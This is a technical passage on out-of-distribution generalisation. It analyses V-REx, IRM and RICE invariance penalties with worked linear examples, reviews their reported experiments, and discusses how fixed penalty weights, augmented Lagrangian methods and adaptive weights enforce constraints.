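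The second theorem does not assume linearity, but it requires equal risks under every possible intervention on the inputs and a loss that only the true probabilities minimise, such as logistic loss. In each environment that fixes the whole input at some x, the true distribution of Y given its causes has the lowest possible risk, and by the third assumption that risk is the same for all x. Any other predictor is wrong at some x and has a higher risk in the environment that fixes the input there. Because the theorem requires infinitely many environments, Krueger and colleagues offer it only as insight into the method.

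*Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization* later proves a linear result that needs fewer interventions and requires only Y to be a linear function of its causes. A baseline environment and one environment that fixes or shifts each effect of Y can be enough, provided the other inputs vary independently enough of one another. The causal predictor must still have the same risk in every environment.

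### The linear example without equal noise

The linear example violates that last requirement. For a predictor aX1 + bX2, the risk is

R_s = s[(1 − a − b)² + (1 − b)²] + b².

The risks at s = 20 and s = 10 differ by ten times the term in square brackets. That term is a sum of two squares, so it is zero only when both squares are zero, which requires b = 1 and a = 0. The only predictor with equal risks therefore uses X2 alone, the spurious feature, and has a risk of 1 in both environments. Scalar IRM instead selects X1 alone, whose risks of 10 and 20 have a variance of 25.

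Finite penalty weights move the solution in the same direction. For any b, the best a is 1 − b, and setting the derivative of the V-REx objective to zero then gives 64a + 100λa³ = 4. The solution at λ = 0 is the ERM predictor, and a falls steadily as λ increases.

| λ | Weight on X1 | Weight on X2 | Risk, s = 10 | Risk, s = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ERM) | 0.063 | 0.938 | 0.918 | 0.957 |
| 100 | 0.047 | 0.953 | 0.931 | 0.952 |
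| 10,000 | 0.015 | 0.985 | 0.973 | 0.975 |
| Limit as λ → ∞ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

V-REx therefore relies on X2 more than ERM does at every positive λ. If an intervention holds X2 at 100 in the environment with s = 10, the predictor that uses X2 alone has a risk of 10,020, and the ERM predictor has a risk of 8,808.

This does not contradict the theorems, because s sets the variance of the noise in Y as well as the variance of X1, so the environments differ by more than interventions on the inputs. The causal predictor's risk equals the noise variance of Y, which changes between environments, so the equal-risk constraint excludes that predictor.

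The outcome depends on which noise variances change. *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization* solves the same system with separate noise variances for X1, Y and X2. The table gives the lowest-risk predictor among those whose risks are equal across environments, assuming that variances that change together rise together.

| Noise that changes | Equal-risk solution |
|---|---|
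| X2 only, or X1 and X2 | X1 alone |
| Y only, or X1 and Y | X2 alone |
| X1 only | A mix, with more weight on X1 if Y has less noise than X2, and more on X2 if Y has more |
| Y and X2, or all three | None |

When only the noise in X1 changes, the risks are equal whenever the two weights add up to 1. Among these solutions, the one with the lowest risk weights X1 and X2 in inverse proportion to the noise variances of Y and X2, respectively. *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization* gives the solution as X1 alone or X2 alone, depending on which noise is smaller, but using both gives a lower risk than either alone. The equal-risk solution therefore uses X2 even though the noise in Y is the same in every environment. The first theorem does not apply here because no environment intervenes on X2.

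The better solution depends on what may change after training. If the noise in Y can grow without limit while X2 continues to track Y, a predictor that uses only X2 keeps a constant risk, while the risk of one that uses only X1 becomes arbitrarily large. *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization* therefore recommends equal risks when the goal is stable performance across environments like these, and IRM's condition when the goal is to find causes. Arjovsky and colleagues' version of the problem caps the noise in Y and allows any intervention on X2, which favours the predictor that uses only X1.

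### The 2020–21 experiments

On Colored MNIST, Krueger and colleagues kept the network and settings from the IRM experiment and replaced only the penalty. V-REx reached 68.7 ± 0.9% accuracy on the test environment, compared with 66.9 ± 2.5% for IRM, 66.1 ± 1.5% for MM-REx and 22.3 ± 4.6% for group DRO. The difference between V-REx and IRM is smaller than IRM's standard deviation. Krueger and colleagues also acknowledge that the settings behind the results for all three invariance methods were tuned on the test set.

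The penalty's timing mattered a great deal. A strong penalty early in training pushed the network towards a constant output, while a penalty introduced after the network had begun to memorise examples had little effect. Krueger and colleagues suggest raising λ when accuracy on the training examples starts to exceed accuracy on held-out examples from the same environments. This rule needs no test data, but they devised it from Colored MNIST runs and did not try it on another task.

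Krueger et al. expected V-REx to have a clearer advantage over IRM under covariate shift, in which the mix of inputs changes but the relation between input and label does not. The full input already satisfies IRM's constraint, so IRM has nothing to correct. Unequal risks can still reveal a problem with ERM's solution. Suppose a model cannot tell positive inputs from negative ones, and the loss is 3 for missing a positive and 1 for a false alarm. If positives make up 10% and 20% of the two training environments, ERM always answers "negative", for an average loss of 0.45. The equal-risk solution is to answer "positive" at random three times out of four, which has an expected loss of 0.75 whatever the proportions. In an environment where 90% of inputs are positive, ERM's loss rises to 2.7.

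Three variants of Colored MNIST combined such a shift with the changing link between colour and label:

- **Class imbalance:** the proportion of digits from 0 to 4 differed between the training environments.
- **Digit imbalance:** the proportion of 1s, 2s, 6s and 7s differed, with 0s and 5s removed.
- **Colour imbalance:** each colour had two versions, and their proportions differed.

V-REx was more accurate than IRM on all three with the original settings. To check whether poor settings were to blame, Krueger and colleagues tried 340 random combinations of settings for each level of imbalance, with λ between 100 and 1,000,000. Under strong imbalance, no combination brought IRM above chance on the test environment. V-REx beat chance in 4.4% of trials with class imbalance, 23.7% with digit imbalance and 2.0% with colour imbalance. V-REx can therefore work where IRM fails, but few settings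 succeed, and finding them without test data would be difficult.

In the simulated robot control tasks, the agent received a noisy version of the robot's state and a noise-free copy of one or two of the state's components. The copy was more informative, but the two training environments multiplied it by 1 and 2, and the test environment multiplied it by 3. Krueger and colleagues tuned the penalties on one task, balancing a pole on a cart, and evaluated them on two others, walking and spinning an object with a finger. V-REx outperformed both IRM and ERM on these two, over ten runs per task. This is better evidence than the Colored MNIST score because the penalty settings were tuned on a different task.

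IRM did better on the unequal-noise tasks, the larger versions of the linear example from the IRM experiments. When the noise in the effects of Y changed, both methods recovered the causal weights almost exactly. When the noise in Y changed, V-REx failed, as the derivation above suggests. In one such task, the mean squared error on the weights of the effects was 19.2 for V-REx and 0.10 for IRM.

Krueger and colleagues tried to correct for the noise by subtracting the variance of Y from each environment's risk before comparing the risks. In the same task, this reduced the error on the effects to 1.04 but raised the error on the causes from 0.04 to 0.77. It also made the results worse where the noise in Y was constant.

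The small linear example suggests why. The variance of Y there is 2s, and the lowest-risk predictors that satisfy the corrected constraint are 0 and 2X1. Subtracting the noise variance, s, would give the correct predictor, X1. But s is also the risk of the causal predictor, so computing this correction would normally require having already found that predictor.

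## How RICE penalises changes under chosen transformations

IRM and V-REx infer which features are spurious from differences between the training environments. RICE (Regularized training with Invariance on Causal Essential set) takes this information from the user. For example, a user who knows that the background doesn't affect whether an animal is a cow can paste the cow onto a new background and require the model to give the same output for both pictures. Wang, Yi and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-distribution Generalization with Causal Invariant Transformations*, turned this idea into a penalty and proved that, under certain conditions, a single training environment is then enough.

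### The causal model and its transformations

RICE assumes that the label arises as

Y = m(g(X), η).

Here g(X) is the causal feature, the part of the input that determines the label, such as the outline of an animal. The noise η is independent of g(X), and the function m combines the two. Every environment has the same g, m and distribution of η. The distribution of X and the relation between η and the rest of the input can change freely.

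A single environment of the linear example fits this model, with g(X) = X1. The model allows X2, a noisy copy of Y, to contain some of the noise in Y. But the environments s = 10 and s = 20 do not fit the same model, because the noise in Y has a different variance in each.

A causal invariant transformation is a function T that changes the input without changing its causal feature, so that g(T(x)) = g(x) for every x. In the linear example, any change to X2 alone qualifies. Wang and colleagues prove that the full set of these transformations determines g, up to a relabelling of its values, so knowing them all amounts to knowing the causal feature. The transformations may be easier to identify, however. Nobody can write down a formula for g that picks out a cow's outline, because the pixels differ between photographs, but anyone can see that changing the background doesn't change the outline.

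The full set of causal invariant transformations may be very large, so RICE uses a smaller one, called a causal essential set. A set of these transformations is essential if, for any two inputs with the same causal feature, some finite sequence of transformations from the set turns the first input into the second. If the causal invariant transformations are the rotations by 1, 2, …, 360 degrees, the one-degree rotation is an essential set by itself, because repeating it produces all the others.

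### Why one environment can be enough

The main theorem concerns a constrained problem in a single training environment e:

minimise R_e(f) over f,

subject to: f(T(x)) = f(x) for every input x and every T in a causal essential set.

The solutions are exactly the best predictors based on g(X). Each of them is also minimax-optimal, which means that no predictor has a lower OOD risk over all the environments that the causal model allows. The argument has three steps:

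1. Take two inputs with the same causal feature. A sequence of transformations leads from one to the other, and the constraint keeps the output of f the same at every step. So f gives both inputs the same output, and can depend on x only through g(x).
2. Among predictors of this kind, the one with the lowest risk in environment e makes the best possible prediction for each value of g(X). The relation between g(X) and Y is the same everywhere, so these predictions are also the best ones in every other environment.
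3. Now take a rival that also uses other parts of the input. For any environment, the causal model allows another with the same inputs in which η is independent of the whole input. There, the other parts carry no extra information about Y, so the rival does no better than the causal predictor. The causal predictor has the same risk in both environments, so its worst risk cannot exceed the rival's.

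The second step needs the training environment to contain every value of the causal feature that occurs in other environments. A model cannot learn the right output for an outline it has never seen, whatever backgrounds the user supplies. A related theorem in *Why Domain Generalization Fail?* (2025) makes an explicit assumption about this, called causal support, under which having every invariance-preserving transformation is equivalent to having sufficient and diverse training environments. The paper considers both impractical in general.

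IRM and V-REx need an environment label on each training example, and enough environments to expose the spurious features. RICE instead needs suitable transformations, which is also a demanding requirement. It needs no environment labels if the user already knows these transformations, but it does if a program has to learn them from differences between environments, as in some of the experiments below.

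### From the constraint to the penalty

To build the penalty, Wang and colleagues measure how much the output changes. Let D(u, v) be zero when the outputs u and v are equal and positive otherwise, like the squared distance between them. At a single input x, the model meets the constraint if D(f(x), f(T(x))) is zero for every T in the set, which is the same as saying that the largest of these values is zero. Averaging the largest value over the training distribution gives the constraint

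E_e[max over T of D(f(X), f(T(X)))] = 0.

Moving the left-hand side into the objective gives RICE:

minimise over f: R_e(f) + λ E_e[max over T of D(f(X), f(T(X)))].

The penalty does not involve Y. It also compares outputs one input at a time, while the IRMv1 and V-REx penalties depend only on averages over an environment. Training goes as follows:

1. Before training, apply every transformation in the set to every training input and store the results.
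2. Draw a minibatch of original examples and compute their average loss.
3. For each example, compare the model's output on the original with its output on each transformed copy, and keep the largest difference.
4. Average these differences over the minibatch, multiply by λ and add the average loss.
5. Differentiate the total with respect to the model's parameters, and move the parameters a small step against the gradient.

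The update rule in the March 2022 preprint subtracts the loss gradient but adds the penalty gradient. As written, this would push the model to change its output as much as possible under the transformations. Minimising the stated objective by gradient descent requires subtracting both, so the plus sign is presumably a misprint.

The linear example shows the penalty at work. Use only the environment s = 10, and let the single transformation add 1 to X2. For a predictor aX1 + bX2, the output then changes by b. With squared distance as D, the objective is

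10(1 − a − b)² + 10(1 − b)² + b² + λb².

The best a is again 1 − b, and setting the derivative with respect to b to zero gives

b = 10/(11 + λ).

At λ = 0 this is the ERM weight for that environment, 10/11. It falls to 0.09 at λ = 100 and 0.001 at λ = 10,000, so the predictor approaches X1 alone but never reaches it at any finite λ. V-REx moved in the opposite direction on this problem, even with two environments. RICE succeeds because the user has already identified X2 as the spurious feature.

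Adding 1 to X2 does not form an essential set by itself, because it cannot turn X2 = 0 into X2 = 0.5. It is enough here because a linear predictor whose output stays the same when X2 shifts by 1 does not depend on X2 at all. A more flexible model could still use the fractional part of X2, which the shift leaves unchanged. The set of all shifts of at most 1 in either direction is essential and would prevent this.

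### A precursor with rotated and shifted images

Yang, Wang and Heinze-Deml (2019) had already used a penalty of the same form as RICE's in *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness*. They had a narrower purpose, which was to make image classifiers withstand small rotations and shifts. They measured success by the worst-case loss, where each image's loss is the highest that any permitted transformation of it produces.

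They first compared this with the constrained problem of minimising the ordinary loss over models that give every permitted version of an image the same output. They proved that any solution of the constrained problem also minimises the worst-case loss, provided the available models include all invariant functions. If the permitted transformations also never affect the label, the predictor with the lowest worst-case loss has the lowest ordinary loss too, so requiring invariance does not reduce accuracy when data is unlimited.

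Neural networks cannot in general meet such a constraint exactly, so Yang and colleagues trained them with a penalty. One version penalised the squared distance between outputs, and another used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much two sets of class probabilities differ. To approximate the worst transformation, they drew ten at random for each image at each training step and kept the one with the largest loss or penalty.

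The table shows their accuracy on CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) and SVHN (photographs of house numbers). In the worst-case columns, an image counts as correct only if the model classifies it correctly under all 775 combinations of rotation (up to 30 degrees) and shift (up to three pixels).

| Training method | CIFAR-10, original images | CIFAR-10, worst case | SVHN, original images | SVHN, worst case |
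|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 92.1% | 9.5% | 95.5% | 18.9% |
| Random transformations | 89.9% | 58.3% | 94.0% | 82.6% |
| Random transformations, with KL penalty | 89.3% | 73.5% | 96.2% | 90.7% |
| Worst of ten transformations | 91.8% | 71.2% | 96.0% | 90.4% |
| Worst of ten transformations, with KL penalty | 90.4% | 77.5% | 96.1% | 92.7% |
| Network with built-in symmetries, random rotations | 93.1% | 71.6% | 95.1% | 84.9% |

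The second and third rows both use random transformations from the same range. Adding the penalty raised worst-case accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 15 points, so comparing the outputs gave a large gain on top of training on more varied images. Yang and colleagues chose λ by worst-case accuracy on the test set, which favours the penalised methods, but they also report that a wide range of values beat training without a penalty.

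The penalised networks were still not invariant. For about 13% of the CIFAR-10 test images, the network trained with the strongest method in the table classified the original correctly but misclassified it under some small rotation or shift.

The last row comes closest to comparing a penalty with a constraint, because building symmetries into a network restricts the available models. But this network covers shifts, reflections and rotations by multiples of 90 degrees, while the test used rotations of up to 30 degrees. The network's lower score therefore does not show that a penalty works better than a constraint that covers the tested transformations.

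### Transformations that change the label

A user can be wrong about which transformations leave the causal feature unchanged. Wang and colleagues say that rotation does not change the meaning of a handwritten digit, but a 6 turned upside down looks like a 9. A model that gives the same output for every rotation of an image cannot tell the two apart. If all ten digits are equally common, its accuracy is at most 90%, because it can classify at most half of the 6s and 9s correctly.

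The theorem still holds, since a half turn is not a causal invariant transformation for this task. But the penalty does not reveal that the transformation is invalid, because it is zero for a model that cannot distinguish 6s from 9s, just as it would be if the transformation were valid. The training loss on 6s and 9s would be high, but a user might attribute that to the model giving up a spurious feature, which usually raises training loss.

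Rotating a digit by one degree never changes how a person reads it, but 180 such rotations turn a 6 into a 9. So if a model satisfies the constraint at every input, transformations that each look harmless can together impose an invariance that nobody intended.

Yang and colleagues avoid this by limiting the total range, requiring invariance only within sets small enough that a person would give every image the same label. They suggest finding the limits by experiment, for example by measuring the angles over which people's reaction times stay roughly constant. Limiting rotation to 30 degrees keeps 6s and 9s in separate sets.

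### Sets that leave something out

In Colored MNIST, a single transformation can be enough. Swapping red and green leaves the digit unchanged, and repeating the swap restores the original image. A model that gives the same output before and after the swap must ignore colour, so one training environment would be enough, even the one in which colour agrees with the label 90% of the time.

Suppose blue digits then appear. No sequence of red–green swaps produces a blue image, so the constraint does not apply to blue images. A model could recognise red and green digits by their shape and assign label 1 to every blue image. Its training loss and penalty would be the same as those of a model that recognises shapes in any colour.

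For most photographs, nobody can list every irrelevant change. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a complete essential set may be hard to obtain, and recommend using whatever valid transformations are available. This is reasonable because each one removes some unwanted dependence, but with an incomplete set the theorem no longer guarantees minimax optimality. The choice of transformations also matters in theory that does not involve causes. *The geometry of invariant learning* (2026) bounds the gap between training error and error on new data when a model trains on transformed copies, and one of the three terms in its bounds measures sensitivity to the choice of transformations.

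### Constraints checked only on training inputs

Even with a complete and valid set of transformations, the penalty can fail to enforce invariance in practice, because the theorem requires f(T(x)) = f(x) at every possible input, while the penalty averages only over inputs from the training environment.

Suppose that every training image is upright, that all rotations are valid and that the essential set consists of the one-degree rotation T. The proof relies on the chain

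f(x) = f(T(x)) = f(T(T(x))) = …

If T rotates an image by one degree and every training image is upright, the penalty compares f(x) with f(T(x)) for each training image x. It does not compare the outputs for copies of x rotated by one and two degrees, because neither copy is a training input. A model can therefore have zero penalty and still give arbitrary outputs for images rotated by 90 degrees.

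Wang and colleagues state that a zero penalty implies f(T(x)) = f(x) "almost surely", which allows exceptions for inputs that have probability zero in the training environment, such as rotated images. The proof in their appendix does not rule out these exceptions, because it assumes equality at every input and then applies it to each intermediate image in the chain. More upright training images would not help, so this is a different problem from a network memorising its training inputs.

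There are two simple remedies, but both add computation and so reduce the saving from the theorem's small set of transformations. One is to compare each training image directly with copies from the whole range of rotations, as Yang and colleagues did for angles up to 30 degrees. The other is to apply the penalty to the transformed copies as well, so that it also covers the later links.

### The RICE experiments

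Wang and colleagues first tested RICE on a simulated problem for which they could write down an essential set. The input is a triangle with one corner at the origin, and the label is twice its area plus noise. The noise is related to the direction the triangle points, so direction helps predict the label, but this relation varies between environments. Rotations, reflections, certain shears, and stretching one edge while shrinking another leave the area unchanged.

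The experiment used 1,000 training examples from one environment and five fixed transformations. These transformations do not form an essential set, because they can turn a given corner to only 24 directions, but the model was a simple formula built from squares and products of the coordinates. Over 200 simulations, ERM had the lowest error when the test data resembled the training data and the highest when the relation between direction and noise was reversed. RICE's error stayed close to the variance of the noise throughout. Its worst-case error was also lower than that of training on either the average or the largest loss over the same transformations.

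The second test used a dataset of coloured digits different from Colored MNIST. In training, each of the ten digits had two foreground colours and two background colours, while the test images had random colours. The transformation replaced each coloured image with its greyscale original. The other methods also trained on both sets of images, but without information about which original matched which coloured image.

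For the remaining tests, Wang and colleagues used two standard image datasets, each with four environments. PACS contains photographs, art, cartoons and sketches, and VLCS combines four collections of photographs. In each experiment they trained on three environments and tested on the fourth. They had no ready-made transformations, so they used CycleGAN to convert images from the style of one training environment to that of another. CycleGAN learns these conversions without matched pairs of images.

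The table gives test accuracy, averaged over the four choices of test environment for PACS and VLCS. DANN (domain-adversarial neural networks) trains features to have similar distributions in every environment.

| Method | Coloured digits | PACS | VLCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 13.3% | 85.5% | 77.5% |
| Group DRO | 14.1% | 84.4% | 76.7% |
| IRM | 15.8% | 83.5% | 78.5% |
| DANN | 28.1% | 83.6% | 78.6% |
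| RICE | 96.9% | 88.4% | 79.3% |

The result on coloured digits is striking, but RICE used the greyscale originals, which show the same digits with the colour perfectly removed. Someone with naturally coloured data would not have such images.

The objective alone also does not explain the result. Suppose no two digits shared their training colours. A model could then classify coloured images by colour and greyscale images by shape. It would label every training image correctly and give each coloured image the same output as its greyscale original, so its penalty would be zero. But it would classify only about one in ten of the randomly coloured test images correctly.

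ERM's 13.3% suggests that it learned a rule of this kind. RICE evidently did not, although its objective permits the same rule, possibly because the penalty discouraged the network from using colour early in training, before it could recognise the greyscale digits. The penalty would then have steered the network towards a good solution.

On PACS, Wang and colleagues tested whether the generated images alone could explain the improvement. ERM averaged 85.7% with those images and 85.5% without them, so adding them still left it 2.7 points below RICE. Comparing RICE with ERM trained on the same images is also fairer, because they took the other methods' PACS and VLCS scores from an earlier benchmark instead of rerunning those methods. As in the experiments with rotated images, most of the benefit came from comparing outputs.

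The largest gain on PACS was on sketches, where RICE reached 84.7% and ERM 79.3%. For this test, CycleGAN was trained only on photographs, art and cartoons, so none of its transformations was designed to produce a sketch, and the theorem gives no guarantee in this case. Some generated images were also blurred, and a cartoon dog converted to a photograph acquired a grass background. RICE can evidently help even when the transformations are inexact and incomplete. On photographs, where ERM already reached 97.2%, RICE scored slightly lower, at 96.8%.

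RICE's advantage on VLCS is less certain. Its average was only 0.7 points above DANN's, and the results are reported without standard errors. Most of its lead over ERM came from one environment, LabelMe, where accuracy rose from 64.3% to 69.2%. IRM did better than RICE on two of the other three environments, by 2.2 points on VOC2007 and 0.3 on Caltech101.

Wang and colleagues also trained RICE on examples from one environment at a time, which is closer to the setting of the theorem. RICE generally did much better than ERM trained in a similar way. One model trained only on VOC2007 did better on the SUN09 photographs than the model trained on all three environments other than SUN09. These models learned labels from a single environment, but their transformations still depended on images from others, because CycleGAN needs images from both of the styles it translates between.

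## What a finite penalty weight enforces

IRMv1, V-REx and RICE all minimise an objective of the form

L(f) + λV(f),

where L is the average training loss and V measures how far the model f is from meeting the method's condition. (Using the total loss instead, as in the formulas for IRMv1 and V-REx, at most changes the scale of λ.)

| Method | V(f) | V(f) is zero when |
|---|---|---|
| IRMv1 | Squared derivatives of the risks with respect to w | No rescaling of the outputs would lower the risk in any training environment |
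| V-REx | Variance of the risks | The training environments have equal risks |
| RICE | Average of the largest output change at each input | No transformation changes the output on the training inputs |

A finite λ does enforce something, but it is usually weaker than V(f) = 0.

### A tolerance nobody chose

Let f_λ be a model that minimises the penalised loss, and let t = V(f_λ) be its violation. Take any other model f whose violation is at most t. Then

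L(f_λ) + λt ≤ L(f) + λV(f) ≤ L(f) + λt.

The left inequality holds because f_λ is the minimiser, and the right one because V(f) ≤ t. Subtracting λt from both ends gives L(f_λ) ≤ L(f). So f_λ has the lowest loss of all the models whose violation is at most t, which makes it a solution of the constrained problem

minimise L(f) subject to V(f) ≤ t.

This argument holds whatever the shape of L or V, so it covers neural networks, provided that training finds a true minimiser. But the user chooses λ, not the tolerance t, and the same λ can produce a strict tolerance on one dataset and a loose one on another.

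Raising λ never loosens the tolerance. If f_1 and f_2 are minimisers for weights λ_1 < λ_2, each does at least as well as the other on its own objective. Adding those two inequalities gives (λ_2 − λ_1)(V(f_2) − V(f_1)) ≤ 0, so V(f_2) cannot exceed V(f_1). The earlier bound on the V-REx variance also extends to the other penalties. If f* is any feasible model, then

t ≤ (L(f*) − L(f_λ))/λ.

The numerator is the amount by which breaking the condition lowers the training loss. The more a spurious feature lowers that loss, the larger λ must be to guarantee the same tolerance.

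### Models that no weight selects

Although every λ corresponds to some tolerance, some tolerances have no corresponding λ. Ramirez and colleagues show this with the problem of minimising cos x for x between 0 and π/2, subject to sin x ≤ 0.5. The solution is x = π/6, where the loss is 0.87. The weighted sum cos x + λ sin x is concave over this interval, so its minimum is always at one of the ends and no value of λ gives π/6. If λ is below 1, the minimum is at x = π/2, where sin x is twice the limit. If λ is above 1, the minimum is at x = 0, where sin x is 0, well within the limit, but the loss is 1.

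If we plot each model as a point, with its violation V on the horizontal axis and its loss L on the vertical axis, minimising L + λV amounts to sliding a line of slope −λ upwards until it touches a point. If the lower edge of the cloud of points has a dent, the line cannot touch the points inside it at any slope, so no value of λ selects those models. Neural network losses are not convex, so dents are possible, and finding out whether there is one near the desired tolerance would require solving the constrained problem.

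Ramirez and colleagues exempt classical penalty methods, which penalise only the amount by which a model breaks a constraint, usually squared. IRMv1 and V-REx use penalties of this kind, since each is a sum of squares that is zero exactly when the model is feasible. A large enough λ then brings the solution as close to feasible as desired, even if dents in the trade-off curve put some intermediate tolerances out of reach. The exemption fits IRMv1 and V-REx less well in practice, because the classical method raises λ until the violation is negligible, whereas they are usually run at one fixed weight after a warm-up.

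Squared penalties have a different weakness because they flatten out near feasibility. At a feasible model, the quantity being squared is zero, so the penalty's slope is zero too. A small step away then adds almost no penalty, while the training loss may fall roughly in proportion to the size of the step. Unless the feasible model is also a stationary point of the training loss, for any finite λ some small step away from it lowers the objective.

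A penalty with a kink at zero can enforce invariance exactly at a finite penalty weight. In the RICE version of the linear example, squared distance gave X2 a weight of b = 10/(11 + λ), which is never zero for finite λ. With absolute distance instead, the penalty would be λ|b|. The training loss initially falls at a rate of 20 as b increases from zero, so any λ of 20 or more would keep b at exactly zero.

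### The linear example under IRMv1

In the linear example, the ERM predictor has a total training risk of 1.875, and its squared derivatives add up to 0.687. The invariant predictor, X1 alone, has a total risk of 30 and no penalty. The two objectives are therefore

1.875 + 0.687λ for ERM, and 30 for X1 alone.

The ERM predictor and the invariant predictor have the same objective value at λ = 40.96. Below that weight, the ERM predictor has the lower value, so the invariant predictor cannot be the minimiser.

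Above 40.96 the invariant predictor beats the ERM predictor, but it still loses to others. Suppose we keep the weight on X1 at 1 and give X2 a small weight b. The derivatives become 42b² and 82b², so the penalty grows only as b⁴. A slight adjustment to the weight on X1 reduces the penalty further, to 0.8b⁴. Meanwhile, the total risk falls by about 60b. For small b, the objective therefore changes by roughly

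−60b + 0.8λb⁴,

which is negative for small enough b however large λ is. The best b satisfies b³ = 18.75/λ, so halving the weight on X2 takes a λ eight times as large.

Solving for the minimiser without these approximations gives the following values.

| λ | Weight on X1 | Weight on X2 | Total training risk | Sum of squared derivatives | Risk, s = 10 and X2 held at 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
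| 0 (ERM) | 0.06 | 0.94 | 1.9 | 0.69 | 8,800 |
| 10 | 0.36 | 0.77 | 3.3 | 0.28 | 5,900 |
| 100 | 0.74 | 0.46 | 10.4 | 0.035 | 2,100 |
| 1,000 | 0.92 | 0.23 | 18.4 | 0.0024 | 560 |
| 10,000 | 0.98 | 0.12 | 23.8 | 0.00014 | 140 |
| 100,000 | 0.99 | 0.055 | 26.9 | 0.0000075 | 41 |
| Limit as λ → ∞ | 1 | 0 | 30 | 0 | 10 |

The size of the penalty is a poor guide to how much a model still relies on a spurious feature. At λ = 10,000, the sum of squared derivatives is 0.00014, which would probably look like zero to anyone watching a training run, but the model's risk when X2 is held at 100 is about fourteen times that of the invariant predictor.

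### Trouble with very large weights

The very large λ suggested by the table makes the objective hard to minimise. In the linear example, the ERM objective curves about seven times as sharply in its steepest direction as in its flattest. Near the minimum at λ = 100,000, the ratio is more than 100,000. Gradient descent has to take steps small enough for the steep direction, so it progresses slowly along the flat one, where the weight on X2 still needs to fall. Arjovsky and colleagues' sample code multiplies the loss by a tiny number instead of multiplying the penalty by a large one, which leaves this ratio unchanged.

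With a large weight, training can also get stuck at the zero predictor. In classification, this can happen with V-REx and RICE as well as IRMv1, because the zero predictor has the same logistic loss in every environment and no transformation changes its output. In the linear example with λ = 100,000, the IRMv1 objective is 60 at the zero predictor and rises to at least 193 along every path from there to the minimiser.

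The ERM predictor is a better starting point because a narrow valley leads downhill from it all the way to the minimiser. This is the reason to warm up with a small λ, although the earlier results on the two-bit version of Colored MNIST showed that the path is not always so easy.

Even after a warm-up, the gradients of the training loss and the penalty often point in conflicting directions. *Pareto Invariant Risk Minimization* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) found such conflicts for several penalties across a range of penalty weights. On a modified version of Colored MNIST, the accuracy of IRMv1 depended on both λ and warm-up length, and finding a good combination took an extensive search.

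### A fixed penalty against an augmented Lagrangian

Optimisation theory has a standard remedy for the flatness of squared penalties, called the augmented Lagrangian method. Write g_e for the derivative of the risk in environment e with respect to w. The method adds a second term for each environment:

Σ_e [R_e + λg_e² + ν_e g_e].

The multipliers ν_e start at zero, and during training the method repeatedly adds to each one an amount proportional to the current g_e. If g_e stays positive, ν_e grows, which increases the penalty on a positive g_e. If g_e stays negative, ν_e falls, with the opposite effect. Unlike the squared term, ν_e g_e still has a slope when g_e is zero, so it can balance the slope of the training loss at a feasible model while λ stays moderate.

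Huh and Baidya (2022), in *The Missing Invariance Principle Found*, trained IRMv1 both ways, typically with λ around 10 for the augmented Lagrangian. They used two versions of Colored MNIST and a new dataset of images that overlay two wave patterns. In the new dataset, the direction of the broad waves ("shape") matches the label 75% of the time in every environment. The direction of the fine waves ("texture") matches it 100% and 80% of the time in the two training environments and is unrelated to it in the test environment. In the second version of Colored MNIST, the digit matches the label 90% of the time, and the colour matches it 100% and 80% of the time in the training environments but 10% in the test environment.

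The table gives the average training risk, then the average test risk, for one group of settings. The last column is for ERM on data in which Huh and Baidya removed the link between the spurious feature and the label.

| Task | IRMv1, fixed penalty | IRMv1, augmented Lagrangian | ERM without the spurious link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape and texture, regression | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.23 / 0.62 | 0.46 / 0.46 |
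| Shape and texture, classification | 0.69 / 0.69 | 0.40 / 0.51 | 0.47 / 0.47 |
| Colored MNIST, original | 0.69 / 0.69 | 0.62 / 0.69 | 0.57 / 0.58 |
| Colored MNIST, second version | 0.69 / 0.69 | 0.17 / 0.47 | 0.22 / 0.24 |

With the fixed penalty, IRMv1 collapsed on all four tasks. A risk of 0.69 is the logistic loss of a classifier that gives both classes a probability of 50% for every input. Huh and Baidya often saw this collapse even when they applied the penalty only late in training. On the original Colored MNIST, the collapsed networks still had 73% training accuracy and 23% test accuracy, which suggests that the signs of their tiny outputs depended mostly on the colour.

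The augmented Lagrangian raised test accuracy from 23% to 66% on the original Colored MNIST, from 52% to 91% on the second version, and from 52% to 77% on shape and texture classification. In the regression task, however, the training risk was 0.23 and the test risk 0.62, whereas a model that used only shape would have the same risk in both. The training risk was also half that of the model in the last column. Both results mean that the network was still using texture.

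A better optimiser could not fix this, because the fault was in the constraint. In a linear version of the task, Huh and Baidya found a predictor that uses texture and has a lower training risk than the invariant predictor. It satisfies the scalar IRM constraint exactly, so enforcing the constraint more strictly does not exclude it.

Multipliers also have limits. In this report's linear example, a small change in the weight on X2 has no first-order effect on either derivative at the invariant predictor, but the training loss falls at a rate of 60 in that direction. No finite multipliers can balance that slope, so they would have to keep growing as the model came closer to using X1 alone. The usual guarantees for the augmented Lagrangian do not cover such cases, because they assume the constraints have independent gradients at the solution.

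### Letting the weight adapt

A simpler approach is to state a tolerance t and let λ change during training until the model meets it. After each step on the model's parameters, the update is

λ ← max(0, λ + η(V(f) − t)),

where η is a step size. The weight rises while the violation exceeds t and falls when there is slack. The user now chooses the tolerance, and the algorithm finds the weight.

Ramirez and colleagues compared adapting the penalty weight with keeping it fixed on a small classification problem, where the average predicted probability of one class had to be at least 70%. They tried 20 fixed weights spanning six orders of magnitude. The 14 smallest gave averages of 54% or less, and the other six gave about 75% or more. With the same 20 values as step sizes, the adaptive method gave an average of 70% in 15 cases. Its accuracy in those cases was 84%, compared with 74% for the fixed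 weight that came closest to 70%. Ramirez and colleagues acknowledge that a finer search might have found a suitable fixed weight, but each attempt would require another training run. Adapting the weight added only about 5% to the running time.

Plain updates of this kind can oscillate without settling, as they do on the problem with cos x and sin x. Damping the updates stops the oscillation. *Dual Optimistic Ascent (PI Control) is the Augmented Lagrangian Method in Disguise* (Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) proves that one popular form of damping is equivalent to the augmented Lagrangian method when each update of the multipliers follows a single gradient step on the model. More damping lets the method reach more of the constrained solutions but worsens the conditioning, so the user still has to choose how much to apply.

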